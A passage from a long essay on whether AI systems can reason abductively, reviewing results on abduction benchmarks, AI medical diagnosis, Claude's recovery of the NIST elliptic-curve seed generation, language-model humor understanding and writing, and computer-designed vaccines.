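Even so, each story gives the solver all the clues and a complete list of answers. The Paris police in Poe's "The Murders in the Rue Morgue" might have solved the case if they had been given a list of suspects that included the orangutan.

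### Choosing, producing and gathering evidence

The rest of AbductionBench, which came out in November 2026, covers tasks that True Detective leaves out. It combines 27 existing datasets from ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and science. In 21 of them the model gets all the evidence at the start, in five it has to ask questions or run tests, and in one it gets the evidence in stages. The scores below are averages over all the models that took each test.

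| Dataset | Task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ART | Choose an explanation that connects two events | 84.5% |
| ART | Write the explanation | 38.2% |
| e-CARE | Choose an explanation for an everyday event | 82.8% |
| e-CARE | Write the explanation | 47.5% |
| VivaBench | Gather findings on a simulated patient and make a diagnosis | 34.2% |
| Med-Inquire | Gather findings on a simulated patient and make a diagnosis | 17.5% |
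| AthenaBench | Name the hackers behind an attack as clues arrive | 19.8% |
| Cloud-OpsBench | Investigate a failed computer system and find the fault | 2.8% |

ART and e-CARE give the cleanest comparison, because each dataset appears in both forms. Scores roughly halve when the model has to write the explanation itself. Part of that drop comes from how answers are scored. The original e-CARE offers two options, so guessing would score 50%, but guessing would almost never produce the right written explanation. Another language model also judges whether the written answer matches a reference answer, and everyday events often have several good explanations. If a neighbor comes home soaked, a lawn sprinkler is as good a guess as a burst hose, but the reference answer may include only one of them.

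Models did much better on some open-ended tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 78.7% on UNcommonsense, the benchmark of unlikely outcomes. Asking models to write out their reasoning helped when they had to chain facts together, and raised one small model's score on a logic test from 13.3% to 68.0%. But writing out their reasoning often made them do worse when they had to come up with an idea. It lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score on a set of materials-science problems from 76.7% to 64.7%.

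Models did worst when they had to find the evidence or wait for it. The best score was 58% on VivaBench and 10% on Cloud-OpsBench, where half the models scored zero. These datasets use different cases from the others, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the difficulty comes from gathering evidence. We can learn more from the questions the models asked and the tests they ran. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, 52% of first choices were relevant to the correct answer, but only 25% of late ones. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the share fell from 37% to 18%. Some of this decline is because easy cases end early, so more of the late choices come from hard cases.

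The results on DDXPlus, one of the medical tests, look odd. The model questions a patient and picks from a fixed list of diseases. Gemma-4-E2B, one of the smallest models, scored 44%, while Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best model overall, scored 22%. The "patient" is a text search over a recorded questionnaire, so the score may depend on whether the model words its questions in a way the search can match.

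AthenaBench comes closest to a whodunit. The model has to say which known hacking group carried out an attack. Over four to six turns, it receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, such as the group's apparent motive, its techniques and earlier incidents, and it names a suspect after each turn. In 314 of 400 runs (78.5%), the model named the same group every time. The final scores imply that this answer was wrong throughout in at least 242 of those runs. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right last one, and two went from right to wrong. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48% of its runs but never found the right group.

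When a detective does this, people call it tunnel vision. But these tests probably understate what AI can do. The strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were not tested, and four of the eight models were small enough for the researchers to run themselves. In the tasks with several turns, Salimi and colleagues also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini-3.8-Flash, which cannot work without it. This left the models little or no chance to compare their current suspect with the new evidence before answering. With more reasoning, they might switch suspects much more often. The researchers also ran each of these multi-turn cases only once per model and did not systematically check the model that did the marking.

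### Hidden changes and exceptions

Two other benchmarks use small artificial systems in which a program can check the answer, so they don't rely on an answer key that lists only one of several good explanations.

*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces Elenchos, which tests whether a model can work out a hidden change to a system from the system's behavior. The model gets a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for describing computations), and a second version whose rules may differ. The model must determine whether anything has changed and, if so, what.

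A pocket calculator illustrates the task. Suppose it gives 5 for 2 + 3 and 6 for 2 × 3, but 20 for 2 + 3 × 4, which should be 14. The explanation is that the calculator now adds before it multiplies.

Models often noticed that a system had changed but struggled to identify the rule responsible. When several changes interacted, they frequently found only some. Yet they only had to choose from a fixed catalog of possible changes, which is why Salimi and colleagues class Elenchos as a selection task. Longer reasoning helped only modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call that evidence preliminary.

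Batzoglou, in *ABD*, asks for a general rule about exceptions. Each problem starts from a default, typically of the form

∀x (Ante(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Cons(x)).

In words, everything that meets the condition Ante also has the property Cons, unless it is abnormal (Ab). For example, all birds fly unless they are abnormal. The model receives several worlds of 9 to 12 objects, some of which break this default rule. It has to write one formula that defines which objects are abnormal, so that the rule holds in every world.

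If the flightless birds in every world are penguins, "birds that swim" would be a valid rule. It would also mark ducks as abnormal for no reason. A model could even declare every bird abnormal, which is valid and useless. Batzoglou therefore uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas exactly, to test whether each rule is valid and to count its exceptions. The score is

gap = exceptions under the model's rule − fewest exceptions that would repair the worlds.

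Eleven models attempted 600 problems. The most reliable ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, still marked about 1 to 1.5 more objects per world than the minimum. This comparison is slightly harsh on the models, because the solver that finds the minimum may pick different exceptions in each world, and there may be no single rule that can match it.

Batzoglou also tested the rules on new worlds. In two of the benchmark's three versions, the number of unnecessary exceptions roughly doubled. In the third, where some facts are unknown and the rule has to work whatever they turn out to be, rules that had worked on the original worlds often failed outright. GPT-5.4 had the smallest gaps, but its formulas were very long and held up badly on new worlds. Like the calendar repair that treated 1900 as a one-off exception, they fitted the known cases without explaining them.

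### Diagnosis as detective work

Medicine has real mysteries with known answers. A physician starts with a few symptoms, thinks of diseases that could cause them and orders tests to tell those diseases apart. The case report later records what the patient had.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO automates this process. "DxO" stands for "diagnostic orchestrator", software that coordinates several AI agents built on an existing language model. It works step by step (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The agents act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*). The system also weighs the expected value of each test against its cost.

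An invented example shows how much a test can improve a diagnosis. Suppose the panel gives disease A a probability of 60% and disease B 40%. A blood test comes back positive in 90% of patients with A and 10% of patients with B. If the panel chooses A after a positive result and B after a negative one, it will be right 90% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9). Even an expensive scan would leave accuracy at 60% if it looked the same in both diseases, because the panel would still choose A every time.

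Microsoft published its results in *Science* in October 2026 and summarized them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that there were 304 hard cases, that physicians without references were right only 22% of the time, and that the system cut estimated testing costs to between a half and a third of those of existing systems.

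The physicians were generalists working alone, but in a hospital such hard cases usually go to specialists or teams. The study therefore shows that the system beats the doctor a patient is likely to see first, which is useful where specialists are scarce, but not that it beats the people who would normally solve the case.

The journal publishes its cases with the answers, so the underlying models may have been trained on some of them. The emergency cases are better evidence in this respect because they came from hospital admissions data. The AI's lead over the physicians was also smaller on these cases, though at 33 points it is still large.

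It is less clear how much the panel contributed. Сизов reports that the study's own data suggest much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the panel's gains were limited in emergency cases. These limits hardly matter to the question of whether trained systems can diagnose, and if anything they count against the idea that engineers had to build in the diagnostic reasoning by hand.

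MAI-DxO also did much better than the models that questioned patients for AbductionBench, even though those included GPT-5.6-Luna. The scores are not directly comparable because the cases were different, and switching off the models' reasoning may have considerably lowered the AbductionBench scores.

Unlike simulated patients, real ones forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and get worse while they wait for results. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish whether patients would do better. A test made up of very hard cases also cannot show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

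### The mystery of the elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026, a Claude model solved a real mystery whose answer nobody knew. It concerned elliptic curves, which secure web connections and digital signatures. The best-known US standard curves have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

where p is a large prime number, as Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains. Someone who knew of a rare weak kind of curve could choose b to produce one. To prevent this, the standard derives b from a published number, the seed, by means of a hash function. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can steer the result. But a designer could still try one seed after another until a weak curve came out.

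The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, which did not explain them when the standard appeared in 2000. Suspicion grew because the NSA had put a backdoor in a different standard, one for generating random numbers.

The best clue seemed to be the memory of Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee thought to have made the seeds. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), he recalled hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but not the exact words or procedure. People tried many such phrases without success. Solinas died in early 2023. That October, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the answer, or triple that if the winner gave the money to a nonprofit (Robinson, *A Good Day for Cryptography*, 2026).

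Three years later, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. Claude found the answer in under half an hour. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, describes the steps:

1. Claude guessed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, the kind supplied with the programming language C.
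2. It wrote a program to check whether pieces of each seed looked like consecutive outputs of such a generator. It tried 34 combinations of generator and data fragment, according to InternetUA's *Claude розкрив таємницю АНБ за 30 хвилин* (2026).
3. It noticed that in some seeds every 32-bit block began with a zero. The probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 5,810. A generator called lrand48 would always do it, because it outputs only 31 bits at a time.
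4. The seeds of the main curves preserved less of the generator's output. Claude used a standard algorithm for such problems, called LLL, to recover the generator's hidden internal number.
5. It then ran the generator backwards to its starting point, which turned out to be a reading of the computer's clock. All ten seeds in this group dated from between May 1997 and April 1998.

The backwards run is possible because the generator is so simple. It keeps a 48-bit number X and updates it by

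Xₙ₊₁ = (aXₙ + c) mod 2⁴⁸,

where a and c are fixed. Anyone who knows one value of X can therefore calculate all the earlier and later ones.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) checked the answer by writing his own version of the procedure. It starts the generator with a clock reading, takes 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed and rejects any candidate that does not produce a valid curve. With the clock at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, candidate number 1,842 is exactly the published seed of P-256, a widely used curve. A seed is 160 bits long, so the match cannot be a coincidence.

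The result makes a deliberate backdoor in the seeds very unlikely. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of them, and any of the first 16 usable candidates after each, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) options. The best-developed theory of how the agency might have rigged the curves assumed 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many.

The NSA's program skipped about half of the usable seeds, including candidate 876 in the P-256 run, and nobody knows why.

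The curves could be insecure even if their origin is innocent. In early December 2026 the NSA announced discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, identifies the affected systems as elliptic-curve cryptography. Wang suspects a weakness, separate from any problem with the seeds, in 256-bit curves in general, including Curve25519, which does not come from the NSA.

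### Abduction, search or both

Cook thinks the seed hunt was mostly brute force. He grants that coming up with possibilities to check took some cleverness, but calls even that "sorta brute force at a higher level of abstraction".

Much of the work was computation, but it covered only 34 combinations. The people looking for the joke faced a far larger search, since six words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 can make 10¹⁸ phrases, before any variation in punctuation or hashing. They would never have found the right answer that way, because it was not among the possibilities they were considering. Claude succeeded by considering a different kind of explanation, and that step was abduction. The zeros fit Peirce's formula too: they were surprising, lrand48 would make them a matter of course, and so there was reason to suspect lrand48. Claude then worked out what followed from that suspicion and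 checked it, as in the propose-and-check loop.

The same case included a similar but smaller puzzle. Four seeds for another family of curves appeared to date from February 1984, far too early. Doubling the clock readings gives April 17, 1998. Anthropic suggests the program may have halved each reading before using it.

Contamination cannot explain the result, and nobody gave Claude a list of hypotheses, so this is a clear counterexample to the claim that data-driven systems can only choose among causes that people have entered. But the idea was familiar, because programmers often started random number generators from the clock and Claude will have read a lot of code that did so. In that respect, the guess was more like inferring a cleaning truck from a wet street than thinking of a new kind of cause.

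It may also have helped that nobody mentioned the joke to Claude. Solinas was an honest witness with a faulty memory, and his story kept people searching in the wrong place for years. The models in AthenaBench similarly got stuck on their first suspect. Claude might have known the story from its training data, but nobody presented it as the leading theory, so this case doesn't show how well Claude would have resisted it.

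Resisting false leads matters more in a murder inquiry, because detectives rarely have a check as decisive as a clock reading that reproduces the seed bit for bit. An innocent suspect can fit all the available evidence. Detectives also have to get that evidence from people, some of whom are lying.

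## Getting jokes and making them

Getting a joke is a smaller job than solving a murder, but the two have something in common. The teller leaves out a fact, and the listener has to infer it. Here is an invented example:

> The landlord told me the bedroom gets plenty of fresh air. He hopes to have the wall back by March.

The first sentence sounds like ordinary praise, so the listener pictures a window and perhaps a breeze. The second doesn't fit that picture, because rooms for rent normally have all their walls. The listener then finds a reading that fits both sentences, in which a wall is missing and the landlord is presenting the damage as an advantage.

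Psychologists call this incongruity and resolution. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mismatch between expectation and observation that the listener resolves in a coherent but surprising way. In a related account from 1985, the linguist Victor Raskin held that a joke fits two "scripts" that overlap but conflict. A script is people's stock knowledge of how a kind of situation usually goes. Here, "plenty of fresh air" fits both the script for showing off a pleasant room and the script for making excuses for a ruined one.

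The joke doesn't mention that a wall is missing. To work that out, the listener has to know that walls keep air out, that landlords talk up their rooms, and that people speak of getting a wall "back" only if it has gone. It also helps to know that winter comes before March. This fits Peirce's formula, since a missing wall would make the landlord's surprising remark a matter of course. The listener has no list of explanations to choose from, so this is hypothesis generation, though of an easy kind.

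A joke is therefore a fair test of the inference Larson had in mind, if it is new. The web is full of old jokes, and many follow a formula that a system could learn to recognize without understanding them. A useful check is to change the joke so that it no longer works. If the landlord hopes to have the *key* back by March, the text has the same structure, but "fresh air" has no second meaning, so there is no joke to get.

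Researchers have tested whether models can recognize a joke, explain it, judge which of several is funniest and write new ones. It is possible to have some of these abilities and not others, since many people can explain a joke they could never have written.

### Recognizing a joke, including a broken one

*Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, could tell if a short text contained a pun. Answers were scored by F1, which combines the share of real puns a model catches with the share of its "pun" verdicts that are right. GPT-4o scored 93% on a standard collection and still scored 87% on 128 puns that the researchers had gathered or written, each paired with a rewording that removed the pun.

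The standard collection made the task too easy because many of its puns used stock patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". In the test portion, 171 of the 173 texts with one of six common patterns were puns. The researchers therefore built a new set in which half the texts with each pattern contained no pun, such as "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic". When GPT-4o called a text a pun, it was right 98% of the time on the standard collection and 80% of the time on the new set.

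They also took 200 puns and replaced the word that made each one work. In one original, long fairy tales have a tendency to "dragon", which sounds like "drag on".

| Replacement | Long fairy tales have a tendency to… |
|---|---|
| Close in meaning to the pun word | wyvern |
| Close in meaning to the hidden phrase | prolong |
| Nonsense with a similar sound | brag gone |
| A random word | tick |

GPT-4o was the best of the seven models, but it correctly rejected only 59% of the texts like "prolong" and 33% of those like "brag gone", which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The models rejected about 80% or more of ordinary sentences unrelated to puns, so they were reacting to the form of a joke.

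The models seem to have relied on memory here. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that in some cases they instead noticed which word belonged there and repaired the joke, as people read past a misprint. But when five native English speakers examined 80 wrong answers from each of three models for the study, they found that GPT-4o had often invented a pun rather than restored the original. In 66 of its 80 answers, it relied on a meaning that the context did not support, and in 50 it paired words that were not similar enough for wordplay.

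The test has weaknesses. Some readers would count "brag gone" as a bad pun rather than no pun, and the researchers concede that their sets may include accidental puns. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores may be a poor guide to current models.

A newer model did well on jokes that only imply something nasty. For *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of jokes, and seven people labeled each one as safe, openly harmful or harmful by implication. In one joke that is harmful by implication, a man says his wife is like treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel, and the listener has to infer that he has buried her.

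GPT-5.2 flagged 87.9% of the English text jokes that were harmful by implication and 90.4% of the openly harmful ones. Its accuracy on all the English text jokes, including safe ones, was 90.3%, so it wasn't simply flagging everything. GPT-4o flagged 78.7% of the implied cases. The jokes came from websites and existing collections, so many may have been in GPT-5.2's training data, and it could have flagged the combination of a wife and a shovel without inferring the burial.

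GPT-5.2's score on implied harm fell to 71.9% for Arabic jokes and to 49.7% for English memes, where part of the meaning is in the picture. The second drop fits LeCun's view that language models should do best when the text contains all the necessary information. The memes were different jokes, though, and may have been harder for other reasons.

### Explaining what is funny

In 2023, Jack Hessel and colleagues turned the *New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest into a set of tests. Models had to match a caption to its cartoon, pick the funnier of two captions and explain why a caption was funny. People matched 94% of captions correctly. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fell substantially short of human judgment in picking the funnier caption.

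A model can sometimes match a caption to its cartoon without getting the joke. In an example from Vural and colleagues, the cartoon shows a giant amoeba in an airplane seat, and the right caption is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." Getting the joke requires knowing that airlines may expect very large passengers to pay for a second seat, and seeing that having only one cell is a poor excuse for taking up two seats. But a model could choose correctly just by connecting "single-celled" with "amoeba", since the other four captions are about things like medical bills and men in a bar.

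*Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) surveyed research on visual humor and ran existing benchmarks on 11 models. The human scores come from the original studies.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Match a caption to a *New Yorker* cartoon | 82.3% | 94.0% |
| Choose the right title for a comic | 83.3% | 97.5% |
| Choose the right moral for a comic | 84.7% | 91.3% |
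| Fill in a blank about a meme | 60.4% | 81.9% |
| Say whether an image is humorous | 74.7% | 85.0% |

People outscored the models on all five tasks, but the table is a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. GPT-4o was the only leading commercial model tested, and the others were open-weight models of modest size. Some scores also look like the result of technical failures. Gemma-4-31B got 22% on caption matching, where guessing gives 20%. It counted the characters in manga panels correctly only 13% of the time, while models a quarter of its size did so more than 85% of the time.

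Free explanation is a stricter test, because the model has to find the point of the joke itself. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, had eight models explain 600 jokes of four kinds, with 150 of each:

- puns on a word with two meanings, such as "croaked"
- puns on words that sound alike, such as "dyed" and "died"
- popular jokes from the website Reddit that need only common knowledge
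- popular Reddit jokes that depend on particular people or events

The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, and counted it as good if it got at least 4 on both. GPT-4o did best, but no model was reliable on every kind of joke. Puns on a single word were the easiest and topical jokes the hardest. In their statistical model, the odds of a good explanation were about three times as high for single-word puns as for topical jokes, and more than five times as high for large models as for small ones.

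Most of the models' difficulty seems to come from jokes that go beyond simple puns, rather than from a lack of knowledge about the news. In the same statistics, the odds of a good explanation were only about 6% lower for topical jokes than for the other Reddit jokes. One of the researchers rated all 4,800 explanations. Two other people rated a sample of 320, and the verdicts on whether an explanation was good matched about 80% of the time.

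In one of the topical jokes, a detergent company can afford a Super Bowl advertisement because of its success in the teenage snack market. The joke never mentions the 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods, so a model has to supply that itself. The full-size versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all identified the reference. GPT-4o Mini's explanation was that teenagers are messy eaters, so their families buy more detergent. That is wrong, but it is an attempt to make the joke's parts fit together, much like GPT-4's wrong guess about Fred's medical condition.

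### Memory or inference

If models mostly remember jokes, they should fail to understand altered ones, but if they infer what a joke leaves out, they should be able to explain a topical joke that nobody has explained before. The 2025 studies give some support to both ideas.

GPT-4o failed badly on altered puns, yet it gave the best explanations of topical jokes. The Reddit jokes date from 2008 to 2019, so the models had probably seen most of them. They were less likely to have seen explanations, because Loakman and colleagues searched for explanations of some of the jokes and rarely found any, perhaps because people seldom ask about jokes that everyone understood. So even a model that remembered both the joke and the event probably had to connect them on its own to explain the joke well.

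The two results are compatible. People also use formulas, and anyone who hears "Old bankers never die" expects a pun. Someone who gets jokes also notices when the pun is missing, and GPT-4o was weak at this. The broken puns therefore count more against its ability to check an explanation than its ability to think of one.

A more decisive test would use jokes about events that happened after the model's training data ends. The model would be given the relevant news reports but no discussion of the jokes, and would see working and broken versions of each joke without being told which was which. People would take the same test. Loakman and colleagues say their work does not assess very recent jokes.

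More written reasoning does not reliably help. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning version of the small model Qwen3-VL-8B was much better than the ordinary version at detecting dark humor (66% against 49%) but worse at filling in the blank about a meme (38% against 50%). The two small reasoning models that Loakman and colleagues tested also did worse than most of the others. AbductionBench found something similar when models had to come up with an idea. However, these models were all fairly small, and developers had trained some mainly on mathematics and code.

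### Judging which joke is funnier

*Cards Against Humanity* is a party game in which players fill a blank in a prompt with the funniest card they hold, often an obscene one. Fettach and colleagues took 4,947 rounds from an online version. In each round, a player had chosen one card out of ten. They gave five models the same choices twice, with the cards in a different order each time.

The models picked the player's card 13% to 18% of the time. Random choice would give 10%, and always picking the most popular card in the hand, without looking at the prompt, got 19%. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to the players. The models agreed with one another much more often, 21% to 45% of the time.

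Some of that agreement had little to do with the jokes. DeepSeek-V3.2 favored whichever card was third in the list, and Grok 4 favored the last. GPT-5.2 picked the same card only about half the time after the researchers shuffled the hand. Most of the models chose bodily humor more often than the players did, and all of them chose cards about politics or identity less often.

These results are weak, but they provide little evidence about whether the models understood the cards. The popularity method learned which cards these players liked from more than 84,000 rounds, whereas the models had no examples of the players' taste. The models also had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

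Disagreement among people also limits the possible score. If 70% of people prefer one joke to another, a judge that always names the favorite will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, and no judge can do better. With ten cards, the limit could be far lower. If 25% of players would pick the favorite in each hand, even a judge that knew the group's taste perfectly would score only 25%. The data contain only one player's choice per round, so the real limit is unknown, but it must be at least about 20% because simple methods score that high.

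People disagree a great deal about jokes. In *HumorGen* (2026), three evaluators compared 60 pairs of jokes and agreed on only 31.7% of them. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Any two of its three human raters scored between 0.33 and 0.45. Ajayi and Mitra chose pairs in which both jokes were funny, so agreement on an average pair might be higher.

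Averaging over a crowd removes much of this noise, and models do better as a result. Vural and colleagues trained a model on discussions of cartoon captions and on worked explanations, then rewarded it for picking the caption that the *New Yorker* crowd preferred. They added a further reward for correct choices if the model's reasoning referred to what was in the picture. The largest version picked the crowd's favorite out of two captions 76.1% of the time, more often than non-experts or OpenAI's o3 did. A model can learn the taste of a particular audience, given enough examples of it.

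### Writing jokes

Early results in joke writing were poor. In 2023, Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting found that ChatGPT mostly repeated a small stock of jokes. The same year, Google DeepMind researchers had 20 professional comedians try ChatGPT and Google's Bard in three-hour workshops at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and online. The Decoder's *AI walks into comedy club and promptly gets booed off stage* reports that the tools struggled to produce good material.

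Ordinary readers rated AI humor more favorably. In 2024, the psychologists Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz compared jokes by ordinary people with jokes by ChatGPT, which SciTechDaily identifies as version 3.5. Nearly 70% of participants rated ChatGPT's jokes as funnier and 25% preferred the human ones, according to Flip the Media's *Study finds AI-generated jokes funnier than human-created jokes*. The researchers also compared satirical headlines by ChatGPT with those by *The Onion*'s professional writers. Participants found the two sets similarly funny on average, according to the researchers, who are quoted in Chortle's *ChatGPT writes funnier jokes than humans* (2024).

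The way people prompted ChatGPT may explain both its repetition and its success with headlines. A model asked only for a joke tends to give the most familiar one, whereas a specific task requires something that fits. Satirical headlines are also short and follow a fixed form, with many published examples. The comedians wanted material they could use in their own acts, which is harder to produce.

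*A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) describes "Lazy Pun Generation", in which models still reuse the same pun words, even though some explain puns at least as well as people do.

Ajayi and Mitra compared newer writers by having nine models respond to the same 400 prompts. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged every possible pair of jokes, which made 14,400 comparisons. Each writer then received a rating R, such that the probability of writer i beating writer j is

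1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

GPT-5 came first with a rating of 1,315, ahead of Kimi K2 with 1,242. GPT-5 should beat Kimi K2 about 60% of the time under the rating formula. GPT-5 won 84% of all its comparisons, while the weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, won 6%. Ajayi and Mitra's own HumorGen-7B, a small model they had trained to write jokes, came third.

On a sample of 90 pairs, the judge agreed with the human raters about as well as they agreed with one another, even though its own jokes came eighth. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, put the models in nearly the same order.

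Even GPT-5's jokes had a familiar weakness. When they lost, the judge's main complaint was that they were clichés.

HumorRank included no jokes by people, so it ranks models against each other but not against professionals. GPT-5 is also older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison with *The Onion* included professional work, but it used a much weaker model and only one kind of joke. The evidence shows that a data-driven system can write a joke that people find funny. It is still unknown whether the newest models can match professional comedians over a whole routine.

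### Understanding a joke without laughing

In ordinary speech, getting a joke is different from enjoying it, so even if nothing amuses a machine, that would not show that it cannot get a joke. The tenant with the missing wall may get the landlord joke and not laugh. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence*. In their account, people first combine clues with background knowledge to understand what someone means, and that understanding may then produce an emotion.

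Ajayi and Mitra define humor as a "cognitive reward" that comes from resolving an incongruity. If the reward has to be a feeling, a system without feelings could resolve the incongruity in every joke and still miss the humor. Tests that ask a model to explain jokes cannot determine whether it feels anything.

They can test inference, which is what Larson's claim requires. If a friend has to tell someone that the wall is missing, that person then understands the joke, but we would say they didn't get it, because they didn't work it out themselves. By this standard, a model that infers the missing wall without help has got the joke, whether or not it is amused. The bet between Marcus and Brundage requires knowing when to laugh at a film, which likewise calls for predicting amusement rather than feeling it.

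Amusement probably matters more for writing jokes than for getting them. Comedians can discard a line that doesn't amuse them before any audience hears it, and use the audience's laughter to improve the rest. A model needs some other check, and humor has nothing like the programs that check proofs or run code. Developers can use another model as the judge, but in *HumorGen* the model judge matched the human consensus on only 58.3% of pairs, when about half would match by chance.

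## Finding new vaccines and medicines

A vaccine has a clearer test than a joke, because developers can count whether fewer vaccinated people than unvaccinated people get the disease. But the count can take years and thousands of volunteers, so developers put candidates through cheaper tests first. The steps call for different kinds of work:

| Step | Question | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Which part of the pathogen should the immune system attack? | Explanation, if nobody knows what protects people |
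| Design the antigen | Which molecule will train the immune system to attack it? | Search |
| Laboratory tests | Can cells make the antigen, and do antibodies bind to it? | Measurement |
| Animal tests | Do animals respond, and does the vaccine protect them? | Measurement |
| Human trials | Is the vaccine safe, and does it prevent disease? | Measurement |
| Manufacture | Can a factory make it reliably? | Engineering |

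Larson's claim applies most clearly to the first step. In the 1790s, the English physician Edward Jenner knew of reports that milkmaids who had caught cowpox did not get smallpox. Cowpox protecting them would explain the reports, so he had reason to suspect that it did. He tested the idea by infecting a boy with cowpox and later exposing him to smallpox.

Developers of COVID-19 vaccines had much less to explain. Research on related coronaviruses had already pointed to the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, so they could go almost straight to design. An AI system can therefore help produce a new vaccine without coming up with a new explanation. Later steps sometimes do require a new explanation, for example if vaccinated animals make plenty of antibodies but still fall ill.

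### Computer-designed vaccines

In June 2026, The Conversation's *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026) reported the first human test of a vaccine whose key component was designed entirely by AI. The vaccine, pEVAC-PS, comes from the University of Cambridge and its spin-out DIOSynVax. It is meant to protect against sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 as well as many bat viruses.

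Its antigen appears to be T2_17, whose design Vishwanath, Carnell and colleagues (2023), in *A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2*, describe:

1. In June 2020 they collected the spike sequences of all known sarbecoviruses and used software to build a family tree.
2. A program calculated a new sequence that was as close as possible to all the viruses on the tree.
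3. The researchers looked up where three known antibodies attach to the spike. Two attach to sites that hardly vary among these viruses, and the third attaches to a site that varies a lot.
4. They changed the sequence so that a sugar would cover the variable site. They hoped that the immune system would then concentrate on the sites the viruses share.

The fourth step is the closest to a new idea, and it came from people, who borrowed it from viruses such as hepatitis C that use sugars to hide from antibodies. The idea also needed testing, so the researchers added the sugar to two versions of the antigen and gave each to six mice. In one version, the sugar significantly improved antibody binding to two of the four viruses tested, but in the other it made no significant difference. The better version became T2_17. Rabbits that received it made antibodies that worked even against an early Omicron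 variant, which did not exist when the researchers designed the antigen.

The results in people were weaker. The University of Cambridge reports that the trial's 39 healthy volunteers had no significant side effects and that their immune systems responded to several sarbecoviruses. But the researchers called the response "modest but variable" and wrote that the vaccine had not shown "broad or robust neutralising activity", according to pharmaphorum's *First human trial backs AI-designed 'universal' vaccine*. The volunteers had already been vaccinated against COVID-19, according to the ISRCTN registry entry, *A phase I safety, immunogenicity and dose escalation study*, so it is hard to tell how much the new vaccine added. A larger trial will come next, and nobody yet knows whether pEVAC-PS prevents disease.

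It is also debatable whether AI designed it. The university credits machine learning, but Vishwanath and colleagues describe a design process based on evolutionary trees, structural modeling and the researchers' own choices, with no neural network. Either way, the trial provides no evidence about what a general-purpose model can infer.

SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine that preceded pEVAC-PS, also relied heavily on computer design. It became the world's first computer-designed medicine in 2022, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *First vaccine targeting SARS virus family enters human trials* (2026). Scientists designed the particle that carries the antigen but took the antigen itself from the virus. A successor, GBP511, protected animals from related viruses they had not been immunized against. It entered a trial with about 368 adults in January 2026, and its developers expect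 results by 2028.

### Specialized systems and general-purpose models

AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes help vaccine designers see which parts of a viral protein antibodies can reach, but they do not provide hypotheses about why some patients recover and others do not. Larson's claim is about general-purpose reasoning, so language models are the relevant test of it, and AlphaFold's success does not count against it.

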